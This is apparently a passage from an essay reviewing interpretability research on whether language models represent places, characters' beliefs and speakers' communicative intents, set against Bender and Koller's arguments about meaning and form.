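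The inferentialist paper takes the more radical position that when a chatbot says a sentence is true, it only expresses a commitment within the conversation and does not report that the sentence matches the world. Invented facts, often called hallucinations, don't favour this position over the view that a chatbot represents the world and sometimes gets it wrong, because we should expect them equally on both views.

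### What do decoded coordinates add?

These theories give different roles to the latitude and longitude that a probe reads from a model:

| Theory | What gives "Cairo" its reference or meaning | Role of decoded coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of use | A history of use that goes back to the city, perhaps with an intention to use the name as others do | Irrelevant |
| Naming practice | People who know the city maintain the practice, and others rely on them | Irrelevant for those who rely on others |
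| Information and function | Internal states that training favoured for carrying information about the city | Helpful, but neither necessary nor sufficient |
| Referential profile | A pattern of uses, distinctions and corrections inherited from people | Helpful, but neither necessary nor sufficient |
| Conceptual role | Relations among internal states, with no need for reference | Helpful evidence of meaning, but neither necessary nor sufficient |

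On the theory of information and function, a model doesn't need to represent coordinates for its words to refer to places, because it could represent Cairo by other information, such as its being the capital of Egypt. Representing coordinates also isn't enough, because the theory requires the right history of training. Researchers could test for that history by comparing a model before and after tuning on feedback. If tuning increased the model's reliance on the latitude direction, and removing that direction made the tuned model's answers about geography worse, that would be some evidence that training had favoured the direction for the information it carries. Questions the raters got wrong could then help show whether the direction tracks the places or the raters' beliefs about them.

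## Do decoded world variables bear on what speakers intend?

Bender and Koller define meaning by what a speaker wants to convey or bring about. Someone who says "It's cold in Oslo" may be answering a colleague's question about the weather, warning a friend who has packed only T-shirts, or politely declining a friend's suggestion of a weekend there. The speaker's meaning differs in each case, but Oslo's latitude is always 60 degrees north, so a probe that read the latitude perfectly would not distinguish the three meanings.

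Oslo's latitude could still help a listener work out what the speaker intends. Cold weather there in January is no surprise, so the listener might suspect that the speaker isn't just reporting it. But Bender and Koller warn against confusing intents with facts about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or lying. For example, someone could say that Oslo is cold to decline an invitation, even during a warm week.

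*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes conversational implicature as intended meaning that a listener must infer from context, shared assumptions and norms of communication. *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models interpret indirect speech, cites Pinker and colleagues' argument that people hint to keep plausible deniability. Even a human listener might therefore be unsure whether the friend has declined.

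A model might recover the intentions behind the text it reads without having any intentions when it writes. A court interpreter, for example, can work out that a witness intends to mislead the jury without sharing that intention.

### Can a learner skip the intents?

One could object that a learner doesn't need to recover speakers' intents to learn the standing meaning of a sentence. A speaker can use "It's cold in Oslo" to inform, warn or decline because, by the conventions of English, it means that the temperature there is low. A learner might find what thousands of uses have in common without working out each speaker's purpose.

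Bender and Koller could reply that standing meanings develop from people's past attempts to convey intents. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a learner has to reconstruct every intent.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) provides evidence about this kind of meaning. In some linguistic theories, a sentence's meaning is the change it makes to the set of situations compatible with the text so far. For example, if a chest contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty, although the text doesn't state this. Li and colleagues tested whether BART and T5, two language models trained on text, track such changes.

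They gave the models further training on two kinds of text, instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers and transcripts of a text-based adventure game. They then fitted linear probes to read the state of each beaker or object. These are the percentages that the probes got entirely right:

| What the probe reads | Single beakers | All beakers together | Single objects or pairs in the game | Whole game state |
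|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Network trained only on these texts | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No model, assuming nothing changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The scores for single beakers and objects are less impressive when compared with the last row, because most things don't change and assuming no change is usually right. The scores for whole situations are better evidence that T5 tracks the changes, but they also show that it often gets something wrong.

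Li and colleagues also used the beakers to test whether the models use these states. They took one text that empties the first beaker and another that empties the second, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first. T5's next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. T5 therefore uses some of this information.

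The contents of a chest in a story are closer to what a sentence means than Oslo's latitude is, because the text can change the contents but not the latitude. But a model could represent the chest as empty without representing why the narrator mentions it.

### Why prediction might reward guessing intents

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a system trained only to predict text benefits from inferring what the writer believes and wants. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe both sets. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes, and is not labeled with the kind of author who wrote it.

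Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and an article opens with five statements from A. Authors who believe both sets would open this way one time in 32, so the odds are 32 to 1 that this author believes only A. A model that infers this should assign a probability of about 98% to the next statement also being from A, while a model that ignores the author would assign 50%.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement, this is about the best possible accuracy, because authors who believe both sets sometimes happen to write five statements from only one set. When he started the network from the average activations for A-only authors, it produced statements of that kind 89% of the time.

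For real text, he assumes that a writer's beliefs B and desires D lead to an intention I, which leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) → I → U

The training data contain only text, not speakers' intents. But earlier sentences are evidence about what a speaker intends, and that intent affects which sentences come next. If "It's cold in Oslo" follows an invitation, "Maybe in the summer?" is a more likely continuation than "Pack a coat." This weakens Bender and Koller's claim that a learner with only text can't test hypotheses about intents. It can check them against the next sentence, although this is a weaker test than asking the speaker.

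Training on prediction favours a correct guess about intent only if the intent affects the text. If the friend declines because of an old quarrel that nobody mentions, a model that attributes the refusal to the weather will predict the text just as well. Andreas also acknowledges that systems that learn hidden variables from unlabelled data often learn the wrong ones. He suggests that labelling even a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help, much as a few labelled places help to align a map.

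Andreas's main example from real text is a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Andreas counts expressing an attitude as a simple communicative intent. This is generous, since words like "love" and "broken" reveal the attitude directly. The unit wouldn't show whether a reviewer praised a kettle to help other shoppers or because the seller paid for it.

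He also discusses an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who asked language models questions that people online usually answer wrongly. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Models can therefore adapt to the kind of author a text suggests. But the Professor Smith prompt stated the professor's aim, so the models didn't have to infer it.

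### What characters believe

A character's belief is closer to an intent because it is a state of mind and can be false. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. The story then says whether Noor saw the swap. There are four cases:

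| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Using the best head, they could predict whether the statement was true with 97.8% accuracy and whether the character believed it with 78.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A probe predicting both at once reached 79.0%, where guessing would give 25%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to show that the models can appreciate that someone else's belief differs from their own.

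The 79.0% is weaker evidence than it seems, because each row of the table has a different combination of answers in its first two columns. A probe could identify the row from those two facts alone, even if the model didn't combine them into a belief. The probe for the character's belief is more informative. A linear formula that weighs the two facts separately can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%, and would usually do worse in practice. The 78.3% therefore suggests that the model combines the facts to some extent.

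Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the case where the character holds a false belief. This raised accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while random pushes had no effect. But accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Both changes could occur if the push favoured the answer that matches the original situation, such as the oat milk, regardless of what the character saw. The odds of choosing that answer rose about fourfold in the false-belief stories and up to about 3.5-fold in the true-belief stories.

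*CARD* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text. It warns that a belief probe may rely on a clause stating that a character does not know something, and it tests probes without that clause. The same control would be useful for Noor.

Mistral-7B-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, so it isn't a clean test of form-only training. *Mechanist* (2026) reports attention heads in Pythia-1B, a base model, that help it distinguish facts about the world from personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others. These heads developed as the model learned to predict text, and disabling them affected its ability to make these distinctions. This makes it more plausible that a model can learn to track who believes what from prediction alone.

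### What a sender wants

The closest experiment to the Oslo example concerns people who share something they have made. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages that end identically, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Just before this ending, the sender says they are proud of it in one message and asks for blunt criticism in the other. Kwon tested whether a linear probe on the activations just before the model's reply could distinguish senders who wanted recognition from those who wanted evaluation.

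Kwon expressed each intent in eight ways and tested the probe on wordings it hadn't been fitted to. The probe was right every time in all six models, while a classifier that counted words did no better than chance. The probe was 99% accurate in two base models, so the result doesn't depend on training to follow instructions.

In a harder version, the sender never says whether they want appreciation or criticism. A birdhouse for their mother's birthday suggests appreciation, and one for a portfolio suggests criticism. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts. To check whether the probe was only detecting warmth, Kwon fitted it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%, so warmth may account for some of the original score.

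Word counts are also a weak baseline, because they can't connect "blunt" in one message with "harsh" in another. Static embeddings can, and they did surprisingly well with places and dates. Until someone tests static embeddings on these messages, it is hard to say how much the language models add.

The models didn't always act on the speaker's intent. Qwen2.5-3B gave unwanted feedback in about a third of its replies to people who wanted recognition. Pushing its activations along a direction related to the probe reduced this to 2%. Three of the six models clearly had this problem. The probe also worked fairly well at telling whether people wanted support or a solution, but in that case pushing the activations in random directions changed the replies as much as pushing them along the learned direction.

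These results bear on what speakers intend much more directly than a decoded latitude does. But Kwon invented the messages and decided what each sender wanted, so the probe recovers what a typical person would mean by them. *CEI* describes a case where the source of the labels mattered, in which models trained on Reddit comments tagged as sarcastic learned patterns that differed from how writers intend sarcasm. A better test would use real messages and ask the people who sent them what they wanted.

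### Does a model have intents of its own?

Bender and colleagues argued in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it. If a base model continues an invitation with "It's cold in Oslo", a reader may take this as a refusal, but on their view nobody has refused anything. Bender and Koller attribute this illusion to our habit of working out what the words mean in English, then looking for a purpose because English speakers usually have one. People became attached to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, even though they knew it was a program.

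Andreas partly agrees. He thinks his encyclopedia network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Within an article, however, its representation of the author controls what it writes, and he argues that a person's intent relates to their words in the same way. But the network may only be simulating an intent. When an actor plays a character who turns down an invitation, the character's wishes guide what the actor says, but the actor hasn't turned down an invitation.

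A person also usually has a purpose before speaking, whereas a language model may not. Andreas points out that a model doesn't start with a fixed set of beliefs, and that each randomly chosen token adds information about the supposed writer. A model could therefore print "It's cold in Oslo" before anything has determined whether the sentence is a warning or a refusal. Researchers could test this by checking whether activations from before the sentence predict how the model will continue.

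A more permissive reply is that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how it works. Andreas, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats a belief as a part of a system's state that reflects what the system has observed, and a desire as a part that shapes its actions but doesn't depend on those observations. By this standard a robot's planning software has beliefs and goals, and he thinks language models sometimes have them in the same sense. Critics can accept this and still deny that such states are enough for communicative intent, especially if they think, as Bender and colleagues suggest, that intent requires accountability.

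If Lederman and Mahowald are right that a model's words can have meaning without intent, the sentence "It's cold in Oslo" from a model could still be true or false, even though nobody was using it to inform, warn or decline.

The case for intents is stronger for chatbots, because training on people's ratings can give them tendencies that persist across conversations, such as trying to answer the user's question. On the permissive view, these tendencies look more like desires than anything in a base model does. But they come partly from the ratings, so they are not evidence that training on form alone gives a model intents.
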